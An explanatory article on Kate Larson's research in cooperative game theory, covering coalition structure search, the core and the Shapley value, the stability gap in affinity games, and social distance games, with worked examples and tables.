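# Kate Larson's research on coalition formation and cooperative game theory

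## Coalitions, payments and stability: the basic ideas

Kate Larson is a computer scientist who studies how agents with their own interests, whether people, firms or computer programs, form groups and share what the groups earn. According to her curriculum vitae, she earned a mathematics degree at Memorial University of Newfoundland (1997) and a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University (2004), has taught at the University of Waterloo in Canada since 2004, and has also worked at Google DeepMind since 2019. Throughout her research on coalitions, she asks which groups will form when every member is free to look for a better offer, and what will keep them together. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Larson* (2026), she recalled first being attracted by the idea that one could think about groups formally.

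Larson uses tools from cooperative game theory, a branch of economics and mathematics that studies agents who can make agreements and act together. A coalition is a group of agents who coordinate their actions, and the grand coalition contains every agent. Computer scientists became interested in the theory because programs can negotiate for their owners and compare far more possible partnerships than a human negotiator could.

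### Three tasks

In *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999) divided coalition formation into three tasks. The agents must sort themselves into coalitions. The members of each coalition must pool their jobs and resources and look for the plan that brings in the most money from outside, net of costs. They must also divide that money. Three delivery firms, for example, would have to decide who works with whom, plan the routes of each joint fleet, and agree on each firm's share of the saving.

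The three tasks are hard to separate. A firm wants to know its share before it joins, the share depends on what other partners would offer, and nobody can make a sensible offer without some idea of how good the joint routes will be. Sandholm and colleagues thought that a single theory of all three would be desirable in the long run, but they studied only the choice of coalitions. Game theorists usually assume the planning problem is solved, so each coalition's value is known, and study which coalitions form and how the members divide the value.

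### What a coalition is worth

N is the set of all n agents, and S is any coalition of them. The characteristic function v assigns each coalition a value v(S), which does not depend on what agents outside S do. The empty coalition has value 0.

The words "whatever outsiders do" limit which problems the model fits. Sandholm and colleagues pointed out that outsiders who already use part of a shared resource can raise a coalition's costs, and that outsiders with overlapping goals can do some of its work for it. A characteristic function cannot represent either effect, though they held that many practical problems involve neither. When computing time is limited or expensive, v(S) can stand for the value of the best plan the members manage to find, rather than the best possible value.

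Much of the theory also assumes transferable utility, which means the members of a coalition can divide its value in any way, as they can money. The payments xᵢ to the members i of a coalition S can be any numbers that add up to its value, v(S). Airiau's (2013) survey of the field, *Cooperative games and multiagent systems*, sums up the assumption as "everything has a price".

A small game from d’Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, will serve as the example. Three people, A, B and C, play a video game in which they can collect gold alone or together. Writing AB for the coalition of A and B, the values are:

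- v(A) = 15, v(B) = 15, v(C) = 0
- v(AB) = 45, v(AC) = 30, v(BC) = 30
- v(ABC) = 60

A coalition structure is a set {S₁, …, Sₖ} of coalitions that divides N, the set of all agents, so that each agent belongs to exactly one coalition. Its value is the sum v(S₁) + … + v(Sₖ). Three agents can form five coalition structures.

| Coalition structure | Value |
| --- | --- |
| A, B and C each alone | 15 + 15 + 0 = 30 |
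| AB together, C alone | 45 + 0 = 45 |
| AC together, B alone | 30 + 15 = 45 |
| BC together, A alone | 30 + 15 = 45 |
| ABC, the grand coalition | 60 |

The value of a coalition structure is also its social welfare, the sum of what all the agents obtain, so the grand coalition is best here. With three agents, we can find the best structure by listing them all, but the list soon becomes too long for larger groups. Larson's first papers address this problem.

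This game is superadditive, meaning that two separate coalitions never lose by merging, so v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common. No coalition structure therefore has a higher value than the grand coalition, and one could have skipped the list. The classical argument that nearly all games are superadditive is that a merged coalition can, at worst, carry on as its two halves did before.

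Sandholm and colleagues did not accept that. Coordination takes time and money, competition authorities may penalise a merger, and a larger group faces a harder planning problem, which it may not solve in time. Strass (2026), in *Cooperative Games*, a lecture at TU Dresden, gives the everyday example of two teams of programmers who strongly prefer different text editors. Each team can do its part of a job in eight hours, but the two might not finish in that time if they had to work as one. Without superadditivity, the best coalition structure can be anything from the grand coalition to everyone alone, so finding it requires a search.

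### Divisions that no group would reject

Suppose the three players form the grand coalition and collect 60. Let x(S) be the total of the payments to the members of S. A coalition S blocks a proposed division if x(S) < v(S), because its members could then leave together, earn v(S), and share it so that each gets more than under the proposed division. The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition blocks. For the grand coalition, this means all payments with x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every S.

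*Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which Larson co-wrote, describes the core as a rough cooperative counterpart of the Nash equilibrium. In the core, no group gains by leaving, much as no single agent gains by changing its own action in a Nash equilibrium.

An equal split of the gold, 20 each, is not in the core because A and B would have 40 between them and could earn 45 without C. In any core division, A and B together must get at least 45 of the 60, so C can get at most 15. The same reasoning limits A and B to at most 30 each. Any division of the 60 that respects these three limits is in the core, because the limits also guarantee A and B at least 15 each and C at least 0. Both (30, 30, 0) and (30, 15, 15) are therefore stable, and stability alone gives no reason to prefer the division where C gets a quarter of the gold to the one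 where C gets none.

### Payment by contribution

The Shapley value selects one division. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, as Hart (2008) recounts in *Shapley Value*. It is based on an agent's marginal contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the amount agent i adds to the value of a coalition S by joining it. If agents join one at a time and each is paid its marginal contribution, the payments depend on the order in which they join. The Shapley value therefore gives each agent the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orders.

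| Order of joining | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| A, C, B | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 10 |

The general formula collects the orders in which the same coalition S is already present when i arrives:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

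The sum runs over all coalitions S without i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of members of S. The members of S can arrive before i in |S|! orders, the remaining agents can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders in all. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

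The Shapley value also follows from four axioms, which d'Eon and Larson set out. The payments use up the whole value of the grand coalition. Two agents who make the same contributions to every coalition receive the same payment. An agent who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing. If one adds two games together, coalition by coalition, each agent's payment in the combined game is the sum of its payments in the two. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Airiau finds the last, additivity, the hardest to motivate, since behaviour in the combined game may have little to do with behaviour in either part.

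The Shapley value of this game, (25, 25, 10), is in the core, and so is stable, because no coalition could earn more on its own. A and B together receive 50 and could earn 45. A and C together receive 35 and could earn 30, and the same is true of B and C. Each agent also receives more than it would earn alone.

That is because the game is convex, which means that an agent's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition it joins grows. A adds 15 on its own and 30 when it joins others, while C adds 0 on its own and 15 when it joins others. In every convex game, as Airiau notes, the Shapley value is in the core. In other games it can fall outside the core. Airiau cites a game in which AB earns 90, AC 80, BC 70 and all three 120, and whose core contains a single division, (50, 40, 30). If an agent alone earns nothing, the Shapley value is (45, 40, 35). A and B block this division because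 it gives them 85 together, 5 less than they could earn without C.

### When every division fails

Some games have no stable division. In the three-agent majority game, for example, any two agents, or all three, together earn 1, and a single agent earns 0. Strass illustrates this with chess, where each pair that plays a game receives a dollar, and with three people one has to sit out.

A division in the core would have to satisfy three conditions:

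- x_A + x_B ≥ 1
- x_A + x_C ≥ 1
- x_B + x_C ≥ 1

Adding these conditions counts every agent twice, so the payments would have to total at least 3/2, as Crosetto shows in a set of class exercises. Only 1 is available to share, so the core is empty. If A and B agree on half each, C, who has nothing, can offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4. B, who now has nothing, can then offer C an even split, and the haggling continues without end.

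The least core consists of the payments that come closest to being stable if every coalition can receive up to ε less than its value. These payments satisfy x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every S, where ε is the smallest value for which such payments exist. If the core is not empty, that ε is 0 and the least core is the core itself.

In the majority game each pair must now receive at least 1 − ε. Adding the three conditions as before gives 2 ≥ 3(1 − ε), so ε is at least 1/3. Equal shares of 1/3 reach this limit, because each pair then receives 2/3, which is 1/3 less than it could earn. No other division reaches it, because the three pair totals always add up to 2. If none of them is below 2/3, each must equal 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for the agent outside the pair.

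Strass reads ε as a fine for leaving. If a pair had to pay 1/3 to leave, it would gain nothing by doing so. An outside party could also pay the agents to stay. That takes a subsidy of 1/2, which raises the total to 3/2 and gives each agent 1/2. With three agents, the calculation takes only a few lines, but the number of conditions doubles with each further agent. Much later, Larson and her colleagues studied how to compute the least core in large games.

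### Groups without payments

Coalitions often have nothing to divide among their members. For example, people who choose whom to share an office with cannot always pay a reluctant colleague to join them. A hedonic game is a game without transfers in which each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition. Instead of a characteristic function, the game has a ranking for each agent i of the coalitions that contain i. If π is a coalition structure and π(i) is agent i's coalition in it, a group S blocks π when every member i of S ranks S above π(i). The core is again the set of outcomes that no group blocks, and the outcomes here are coalition structures.

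The core can also be empty in games without money. Suppose A's first choice of partner is B, B's is C, and C's is A. Each agent prefers a pair with either of the others to the group of three, and likes being alone least. If A and B pair up, B and C would both rather be with each other. If B and C pair up, C leaves for A, and if C and A pair up, A leaves for B. Any two agents would leave the group of three to form a pair, and if all three were alone, any two would prefer to pair up.

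### Binding agreements

All these games rest on the assumption that agreements within a coalition are binding. Chalkiadakis, Elkind and Wooldridge, whose textbook covers the computational side of the field, define cooperative game theory by this assumption, and Gemp and colleagues begin their paper with "fully-binding contracts". Agents in a noncooperative game may still cooperate, but only when doing so is in each agent's interest at the time.

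The core concerns the stage before anyone signs a binding agreement, when a group that could do better elsewhere will refuse the proposal. Once they sign, the players rely on the agreement being binding. In the gold game, C accepts 10 because it believes A and B will hand it over once all three have collected the 60. The threat that keeps C's share down also depends on a binding agreement, because A and B can count on 45 without C only if each can rely on the other to do its part and share the gold as promised.

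Without such contracts, the agents can end up in the prisoner's dilemma, where both would gain from cooperation but, in a single encounter, each does better by not cooperating. Larson gave this example when AIhub asked her which risks from advanced AI people underrate. She said a big one is that many interactions depend on trust and commitment, and researchers do not always have good ways of reasoning about either in multi-agent systems.

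## Searching for the best set of coalitions, 1998 to 2001

Larson began publishing on coalitions with Tuomas Sandholm at Washington University in St. Louis. Their first paper, written with Martin Andersson, Onn Shehory and Fernando Tohmé, appeared in a short version in 1998 and in full in 1999. They studied how agents can find a good coalition structure when there are too many possible structures to compare.

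Game theorists had paid little attention to this question because most of them studied superadditive games, where the grand coalition is always best. Agents also don't need to search if every merger loses value, because they then do best alone. The search is hard when the overhead of coordination and planning makes some mergers lose value while others still gain it. Agents may not know in advance which kind of game they are in.

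### How many structures there are

With n agents there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible coalitions, and the number of coalition structures grows much faster. Let Z(n, i) be the number of structures with exactly i coalitions. A new agent can either join one of the i coalitions in an existing structure or start a coalition of its own, so

Z(n, i) = i · Z(n − 1, i) + Z(n − 1, i − 1)

Three agents can form five coalition structures, of which one has a single coalition, three have two coalitions and one has three. Four agents can form 15, of which one has a single coalition, seven have two, six have three and one has four. Ten agents can form 115,975 structures, and twenty can form about 52 trillion. Sandholm and colleagues thought that listing every structure was practical only with fewer than about 15 agents.

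They also proved that the problem is NP-complete if the input lists only the coalitions with a positive value. A polynomial-time method for solving it would therefore also provide one for a large family of problems that have no known polynomial-time method. One of these is set packing, the problem of deciding whether a given family of sets contains q sets that do not overlap. It becomes a coalition problem if each set in the family is treated as a coalition with value 1 and every other coalition has value 0. A coalition structure worth at least q then exists exactly when the family contains q sets that do not overlap.

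### The coalition structure graph

Sandholm and colleagues arranged the structures in a graph with one level for each possible number of coalitions. For four agents, A, B, C and D, it looks like this:

| Level | Coalition structures | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (top) | {A, B, C, D} | 1 |
| 3 | {AB, C, D}, {AC, B, D}, {AD, B, C}, {BC, A, D}, {BD, A, C}, {CD, A, B} | 6 |
| 2 | {A, BCD}, {B, ACD}, {C, ABD}, {D, ABC}, {AB, CD}, {AC, BD}, {AD, BC} | 7 |
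| 1 (bottom) | {ABCD} | 1 |

A line connects two structures on neighbouring levels if splitting one coalition in the lower structure produces the upper one. For example, lines lead up from {AB, CD} to {AB, C, D} and to {CD, A, B}. Moving down a line merges two coalitions.

### A guarantee from a partial search

Sandholm and colleagues wanted a bound for agents that examine only some of the structures and choose the best of those. The bound is a number k such that the best structure overall is worth at most k times the chosen one. The agents can establish a bound without examining every structure, because the value of a structure is the sum of the values of its coalitions, and most coalitions appear in many structures. If every coalition in a skipped structure has already appeared in one they examined, the skipped structure can't be arbitrarily better than the chosen one.

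Their main theorem is that searching the bottom two levels gives a bound of n, and that no other search of the same size or smaller gives any bound.

The bottom level contains the grand coalition. Each structure on the second level consists of a coalition S and the agents outside S, so every coalition except the grand coalition appears on that level exactly once. These 2ⁿ − 2 coalitions form 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 structures, so the two levels together hold 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures.

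Let v\* be the highest value of any coalition. One of the examined structures contains the coalition worth v\*, and that structure is worth at least v\* because no coalition has a negative value. The best structure overall has at most n coalitions, and none is worth more than v\*, so the structure is worth at most n · v\*. The bound is therefore n. It cannot be lower, because each agent might be worth 1 alone while every larger coalition is worth 0. With four agents, the best structure is then everyone alone, worth 4, while the best structures on the bottom two levels, such as {A, BCD}, are worth 1.

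The analysis assumes that coalition values are never negative. Sandholm and colleagues suggested raising all values by the same amount if some are negative, but this can change which structure is best, because a structure with many coalitions gains more than one with few. Raising each coalition's value by a fixed amount per member avoids this problem, but a bound on the raised values gives a weaker guarantee for the original ones.

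The proof of the theorem's second half starts from the fact that a search guarantees nothing if it misses even one coalition, because that coalition could be worth any amount. The search must therefore include the bottom structure, the only one that contains the grand coalition. Suppose it leaves out r structures on the second level, {P₁, Q₁} to {Pᵣ, Qᵣ}. It must then cover their coalitions by searching structures on higher levels, and Sandholm and colleagues state, with little explanation, that this takes at least r + 1 of those structures.

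One way to see why is to label the coalitions so that agent A is in every P. A can be in only one coalition per structure, so no two P's can appear together, and the P's alone require r structures. In each of these, the agents outside Pᵢ form at least two coalitions, each smaller than Qᵢ. The largest Q therefore appears in none of them and requires one more structure. Leaving out r structures adds at least r + 1 others, so the search has to examine more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures. With four agents, a search that skips {AB, CD} has to examine {AB, C, D} and {CD, A, B} instead, for a total of nine structures rather than eight.

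For 10 agents, the bottom two levels hold 512 structures, or 0.44% of all structures. For 20 agents, the share is about 0.000001%. However, the number of structures to search doubles with each additional agent and passes 500 million at 30. A bound of n is also weak, since with 10 agents it guarantees only a tenth of the best possible value. Still, the earlier algorithms for general games that Sandholm and colleagues knew of guaranteed nothing, because they examined fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures.

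### Lowering the bound

If time remains, the agents should next examine the top of the graph, where each agent is alone. Examining this one extra structure cuts the bound to n/2, rounded up if n is odd.

With four agents, searching the eight structures on the bottom two levels gives a bound of 4, and searching a ninth, the top structure {A, B, C, D}, lowers it to 2. That leaves only the six structures on level 3, such as {AB, C, D}, unexamined. The agents have seen AB in {AB, CD}, so AB is worth no more than the best structure found. They have also seen C and D together in the top structure, so the same limit applies to v(C) + v(D). Therefore {AB, C, D} is worth at most twice the best structure found.

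The search then continues from the top, one level down at a time. It is an anytime algorithm, meaning that the agents can stop at any time and keep the best structure found so far. After the search completes level l, no two coalitions of h = ⌊(n − l)/2⌋ + 2 members have appeared in the same structure. In the worst case, the best structure consists of such coalitions, and n agents can form only about n/h of them, so the bound is about n/h. h grows by one for every two further levels searched.

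Sandholm and colleagues drew advice for negotiators from this order. Negotiators who want a guarantee should begin with the grand coalition, consider every way of dividing it in two, then consider everyone alone, and only then look at mergers. Starting with everyone separate and looking for mergers may seem natural, but it guarantees nothing until the search reaches the grand coalition at the end.

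The team did not know whether this order was the best possible for bounds below n/2. In 2011, Rahwan, Michalak and Jennings, in *Minimum Search To Establish Worst-Case Guarantees in Coalition Structure Generation*, characterised the smallest search for every bound. For nine agents, they compared the number of structures each search must examine:

| Bound | Search of Sandholm and colleagues | Smallest possible search |
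| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 256 | 256 |
| 5 | 257 | 257 |
| 4 | 293 | 293 |
| 3 | 755 | 671 |
| 2 | 10,352 | 2,337 |
| 1 | 21,147 | 21,147 |

The original order is optimal down to a bound of 4. To reach a bound of 3, it also examines 84 structures with one group of three and six single agents, which the smallest search can skip. For a bound of 2, it takes more than four times as long as necessary. Finding the smallest search is a hard problem, but Rahwan and colleagues pointed out that it needs solving only once for each number of agents, because the answer does not depend on the coalition values.

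### Sharing the search among self-interested agents

Agents could divide the work and search in parallel, but each would rather leave the effort to the others. Sandholm and colleagues therefore designed a scheme with random checks and fines. The agents first agree which part of the graph to search, for example the bottom two levels, and divide it among themselves at random. Each then searches its own part and announces the best structure it finds there. A lottery then picks one agent, the inspector, to search another agent's part again. If the inspector finds a better structure than that agent announced, that agent pays the inspector a fine.

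The scheme has no equilibrium in pure strategies, where each agent follows a fixed plan without randomising. If the inspector were sure to check a particular structure, and the fine were high enough, the other agent would examine it, so the inspector could not win the fine and would have no reason to check. If the inspector were sure not to check, the other agent would normally skip the structure, which would make checking worthwhile. In equilibrium, both must therefore randomise. A higher fine makes agents more likely to do their share and inspectors less likely to check, so enforcement can take little effort.

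A high fine also discourages an agent from hiding a good structure in which it would be paid badly. However, the scheme needs someone who can collect the fine, and it assumes that agents make no side deals outside the protocol. Sandholm and colleagues had also not finished analysing the equilibrium. As an agent searches, it learns about the likely value of the remaining structures, and it may decide partway through that searching the rest is not worth the effort.

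### Performance on average

A worst-case bound gives little information about typical games. *Anytime coalition structure generation* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) compared three algorithms on random games with six to ten agents. MERGE starts with everyone alone and works down the graph, SPLIT starts with the grand coalition and works up, and CSS1 is the algorithm from the 1999 paper. Larson and Sandholm generated coalition values in four ways, with 1,000 runs for each. They first found the best structure by exhaustive search, then measured how close each algorithm had come to it after every structure the algorithm examined.

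| Coalition values | Best | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superadditive | SPLIT and CSS1 | MERGE |
| Subadditive (every merger loses value) | MERGE | SPLIT |
| Random between 0 and 1 | MERGE | SPLIT |
| Random between 0 and the coalition's size | SPLIT | MERGE |

None of the three algorithms was best in all four settings. CSS1 tied for first in one and came second in the other three, always close to the best. All three did far better than the worst case. Searching the bottom two levels guarantees only a bound of n, but by then SPLIT and CSS1 had found structures that were on average within a factor of n/3 of the optimum. With seven agents and values that grew with coalition size, CSS1 was within about 1.5% of the optimum at that point.

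Larson and Sandholm explained the rankings by the mean and variance of the structures' values. If each coalition's value is random between 0 and 1, a structure with l coalitions is worth l/2 on average, so the most valuable structures tend to be near the top, where MERGE begins. If each coalition's value is random between 0 and the coalition's size, all structures are worth n/2 on average, but the values of those with large coalitions vary more. Exceptionally good structures are then more likely near the bottom, where SPLIT begins.

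They tested this explanation by making each coalition's value the sum of one random number per member, which gives every structure the same mean and variance. The three algorithms then performed almost identically. This result supports their explanation for these artificial games, but it doesn't show which distribution resembles real coalitions. Real coalitions that share most of their members will often have similar values, but two of the four distributions drew each value independently.

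### Later algorithms

The 1999 search examines whole structures, but an algorithm that can look up the value of each coalition can instead use dynamic programming, which solves small cases first and reuses the answers. Let f(S) be the highest total value the members of S can reach by dividing into coalitions. For a single agent, f is the agent's own value. For a larger S, f(S) is the larger of v(S), the value of S as one coalition, and the best sum f(S′) + f(S″) over all splits of S into two parts, S′ and S″. Working up from the smallest coalitions gives the best structure for all n agents after about 3ⁿ/2 comparisons. For 20 agents, that is about 1.7 billion comparisons, whereas there are 52 trillion possible structures.

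Sandholm and colleagues had included this method, which they took from research on auctions, and recommended it whenever there is time for it to finish. It gives no answer until it finishes. *Coalition structure generation*, a survey by Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues (2015), puts the running time for 30 agents at hours on a desktop computer.

Rahwan and his co-workers had taken a different approach in 2007 with an algorithm called IP, which groups structures by the sizes of their coalitions, so that {AB, CD} and {AC, BD} belong together. Adding up the highest values of coalitions of each size in a group gives an upper limit on what its structures can be worth. Adding up the average values instead gives the average value of its structures, and the best one must be worth at least that much. IP discards every group whose upper limit is below a value that another group is certain to reach. It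 then searches the remaining groups, abandoning any partial structure that cannot lead to a better result than the best found so far. IP can be slower than dynamic programming in the worst case, but it took seconds on random games with 30 agents.

Algorithms that can look up the values of individual coalitions can also give better guarantees. Rahwan and colleagues describe one by Service and Adams that stops dynamic programming early and guarantees a solution worth at least a fifth of the optimum for any number of agents n, in time proportional to n · 2ⁿ. The 1999 search must examine 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalition structures before it can give its first guarantee, which weakens as n grows.

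The fastest exact algorithms now combine dynamic programming with a search like IP's. *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (2024) presents one of these, SMART, and reports that it is faster than the previous leading algorithms on every value distribution tested. Exact methods can still handle only about 30 agents, according to *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025).

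For larger groups, Taguelmimt and colleagues, including Sandholm, developed SALDAE, which handles thousands of agents but does not guarantee a good result within a limited time. It searches the coalition structure graph from 1999 by splitting and merging coalitions, continuing from the most valuable structure it has reached. When it finds a new best structure, it also explores a path between it and the previous best, since good structures may lie close together.

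Another way to avoid the worst case is to assume more about the values. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) proves that, if the values follow a simple random model, certain approximate methods come close to the optimum in polynomial time with high probability. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which covers every possible set of values, including those in which one unexamined coalition is worth more than all the others. *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (2026) applies related methods to a probabilistic version of the problem.

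Progress has been slower where a coalition's value depends on how outsiders organise themselves. Rahwan and colleagues explain that the value of one structure then gives no information about the value of another, even if the two share a coalition, so in general an algorithm has to examine every structure. A partial search can offer guarantees only under further assumptions, such as that a coalition is never harmed when others merge. The search algorithms also ignore payments, so they do not show whether the agents would accept the resulting structure.

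### Bargaining with limited computation

All these algorithms take the coalition values as given, but a delivery firm has to plan routes before it knows what a partnership is worth. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) studies two firms that have limited computing time before a deadline, when one makes the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Each can spend its time on its own plan, the other's plan or a joint plan. A firm that knows it will receive the offer should work only on its own plan, because that determines the least it will accept. If progress is predictable, the firm making the offer should work only on the joint plan when that would be worth more than the two separate plans together, and otherwise only on its own. If neither knows who will make the offer, there may be no equilibrium in pure strategies. The journal version, *Bargaining with limited computation*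 (Larson and Sandholm, 2001), calls the solution a "deliberation equilibrium" because the choice of what to compute is part of each firm's strategy. It also shows that the only equilibrium outcome can be inefficient, meaning another outcome would make one firm better off and neither worse off.

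## Stability compared with welfare and fairness, 2009 to 2020

About ten years after the search papers, Larson and Simina Brânzei, a student at Waterloo, studied whether agents would stay in the most valuable coalition structure. They asked how much social welfare a group has to give up to get an arrangement that no agent wants to leave.

### Affinity games

In *Coalitional Affinity Games and the Stability Gap* (2009), Brânzei and Larson start with the example of seating guests at a party. Alice wants to sit with her friend Bob but refuses to share a table with Chris, who is Bob's best friend. The host wants to maximize the guests' total happiness and also wants them to stay where they are seated.

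In their model, a number a(i, j), the affinity, gives the value that agent i gets from the company of agent j. It can be negative, and a(j, i) can be different. An agent's utility in a coalition S is the sum of what it gets from each companion:

u(i, S) = Σ a(i, j), over all other members j of S

An agent who sits alone gets 0. If Alice gets 5 from Bob and −8 from Chris, a table with both gives her −3, so she would rather sit alone. This is a hedonic game, so Bob cannot pay her to sit with Chris.

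The social welfare of a coalition structure is the sum of all affinities minus those between agents in different coalitions. The best structure with k coalitions is therefore the one with the least total affinity between coalitions, but finding it is still hard in general.

Brânzei and Larson use a stricter test of stability than usual. For them, a group blocks a structure if at least one member gains by leaving and no member loses, whereas usually every member has to gain. Their core is what *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games* (2010) calls the strict core, and they call the usual version the weak core. The core contains the grand coalition if no affinity is negative, and the structure where every agent is alone if none is positive. When agents like some companions and dislike others, the core can be empty.

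### The stability gap

When the core is not empty, Brânzei and Larson measure the welfare lost to stability with the stability gap, the highest possible social welfare divided by the social welfare of a structure in the core. A gap of 1 means no welfare is lost. A game can have several core structures, so they consider the gap for both the worst and the best of them. These two figures correspond to the price of anarchy and the price of stability, which compare the worst and best equilibria of a noncooperative game with the optimum.

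In general, even the best core structure can be arbitrarily bad. The paper's example is a star with one agent at the centre. The centre and one other agent, the friend, each get 1 from the other. Each of the remaining n − 2 agents, the admirers, gets W from the centre, but the centre gets −1 from each of them. The admirers get nothing from one another or from the friend.

With 10 agents and W = 11, the grand coalition is best for the group. The eight admirers get 88 in total, the friend gets 1, and the centre gets 1 − 8 = −7, for a total of 82. But the centre would rather leave with its friend, which gives each of them 1. Every core structure contains this pair and gives the admirers nothing, so its social welfare is 2 and the gap is 82/2 = 41. The gap grows without bound as W increases. With transferable utility, the admirers could easily compensate the centre for staying.

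### Mutual affinities

However, Brânzei and Larson proved that if affinities are mutual, so that a(i, j) = a(j, i) for every pair, the gap is at most 2, even for the worst core structure.

Let π be a core structure and π\* the structure with the highest welfare. At least one agent gets no more in π\* than in π, since otherwise every coalition in π\* would block π. Remove that agent from its coalition in π\* and leave it on its own. At least one of the remaining agents gets no more in what is left of π\* than in π, since otherwise the remaining members of some coalition would block π. Remove that agent as well, and continue until nobody is left.

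Each agent's utility in π is therefore at least what it was getting from its remaining companions in π\* just before its removal. The sum of these lower bounds over all agents is exactly half the welfare of π\*. Two agents with affinity a who share a coalition in π\* contribute 2a to the welfare of π\*, because each gets a from the other, but they contribute only a to the sum, because only the first to be removed still has the other as a companion at that point. The welfare of π is therefore at least half that of π\*.

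For each admirer in the star, the same procedure counts the centre's −1 but leaves out the admirer's 11. The sum is −7, so we learn only that a core structure is worth at least −7.

No bound smaller than 2 holds for all games with mutual affinities. Brânzei and Larson showed this with a four-agent game, and the following game has the same totals as theirs. A and B have an affinity of W, C and D have an affinity of 1, and the pairs AD and BC each have an affinity of W − 1. The pairs AC and BD each have an affinity of −W. For W above 3, the best structure is {AD, BC}, with a social welfare of 4W − 4. A and B block it because each gains 1 by pairing with the other, which leaves C and D to fall from W − 1 each to 1 each. The resulting structure, {AB, CD}, is in the core, but its social welfare is only 2W + 2. The gap, measured as the ratio of the two welfare totals, is 36/22, or about 1.64, at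 W = 10 and about 1.96 at W = 100, and it approaches 2 as W grows.

### Random games

To look beyond such extreme cases, Brânzei and Larson generated random games with mutual affinities and 4 to 10 agents. Each affinity was a random integer from −W to W, and they generated 1,000 graphs for each W. They searched every coalition structure and averaged the gaps over the games with a non-empty core.

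| W | Games with a non-empty core | Average gap, best core structure | Average gap, worst core structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73.3% | 1.002 | 1.016 |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.009 | 1.121 |
| 25 | 99.1% | 1.010 | 1.184 |
| 125 | 99.7% | 1.009 | 1.189 |
| 700 | 100% | 1.010 | 1.194 |

Even the worst core structure usually kept more than four fifths of the possible welfare. The weak core was never empty, though at W = 1 its worst member had an average gap of 1.69. Ties probably explain the difference. If every affinity is −1, 0 or 1, many agents are indifferent between coalitions, and under the stricter test a group can block a structure with their help, so fewer structures survive, and those that do have high welfare. At W = 700 ties are rare, and the two versions of the core have almost the same figures.

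Brânzei and Larson base their guess about the small gaps on another of their theorems, which shows that when affinities are mutual, no group within a single coalition can block the best structure. A blocking group must therefore include agents from different coalitions. It would depend on the affinities between those agents, and many of these are negative.

Random graphs of this kind leave out much of what matters in real groups. Two friends of the same person are often friends themselves, but independent random affinities don't produce such clusters. The simulations also cover only mutual affinities, so they don't show how often something like the star occurs. Finding a weak core in every sampled game also doesn't mean that one always exists. *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (2015) proves that deciding whether a game has a core structure is harder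 than an NP-complete problem, under standard assumptions, even when affinities are mutual and each agent cares about only a few others, so some of these games must have no core structure.

Other random models give less encouraging results. *Generating Empirical Core Size Distributions of Hedonic Games* (2020) reports a significant chance of an empty core in random hedonic games without the affinity structure. In *Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (2024), the agents' values for one another are random numbers between −1 and 1 and need not be mutual. As the number of agents grows, the probability of a Nash-stable structure, in which no agent would rather join another coalition or be alone, falls to zero. Nash stability differs from core stability, but this result is still a reason not to extrapolate from ten agents to a thousand.

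### Social distance games

Brânzei and Larson, in *Social Distance Games* (2011), replaced the affinities with a social network. Agents want to be close to the other members of their coalition, where the distance d(i, j) is the number of links on the shortest path between i and j that stays inside the coalition. The utility of agent i in a coalition S is

u(i, S) = (1/|S|) Σ 1/d(i, j), over all other members j of S

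Two friends on their own each get a utility of 1/2. If a third agent who knows only one of them joins, the agent in the middle gets (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3 and the other two each get (1 + 1/2)/3 = 1/2. Close friends raise an agent's utility, and distant acquaintances can lower it.

Stability limits a coalition's diameter, the longest distance between any two of its members. In a core structure, the diameter is at most 14, however large the network. Two neighbours at the end of a very long chain would get little from distant members and could do better as a pair. Brânzei and Larson thought the true limit was probably lower.

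The loss of welfare can still be large, because a compact coalition can leave many agents alone. In their worst case, c agents all know one another, and each also has c − 2 friends who know nobody else. For c = 10, that makes 90 agents. Social welfare is highest when each of the ten forms a coalition with its own eight friends, which gives it 8/9 and each friend 1/2, or about 49 in total. But each of the ten would get 9/10 in a coalition with the other nine, so they leave together. The other 80 end up alone, and social welfare falls to 9. The ratio between the two totals is about 5.4 here and grows in proportion to √n.

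The gap cannot grow faster than in proportion to √n. In a core structure, at least one of any two linked agents has a utility of 1/2 or more, since otherwise they would leave as a pair. From this, Brânzei and Larson show that coalitions of two or more members have an average utility above 1/4. A core coalition with c members can have at most c(c − 2) lone agents linked to it, because a member with more than c − 2 lone friends would leave to join them. At least about √n agents must therefore be in coalitions, and the gap is at most about 4√n. Dense networks can have few lone agents. Brânzei (2011) shows in *Two Coalitional Models for Network Formation and Matching Games* that the gap is at most 8 if about three quarters of all possible links are present.

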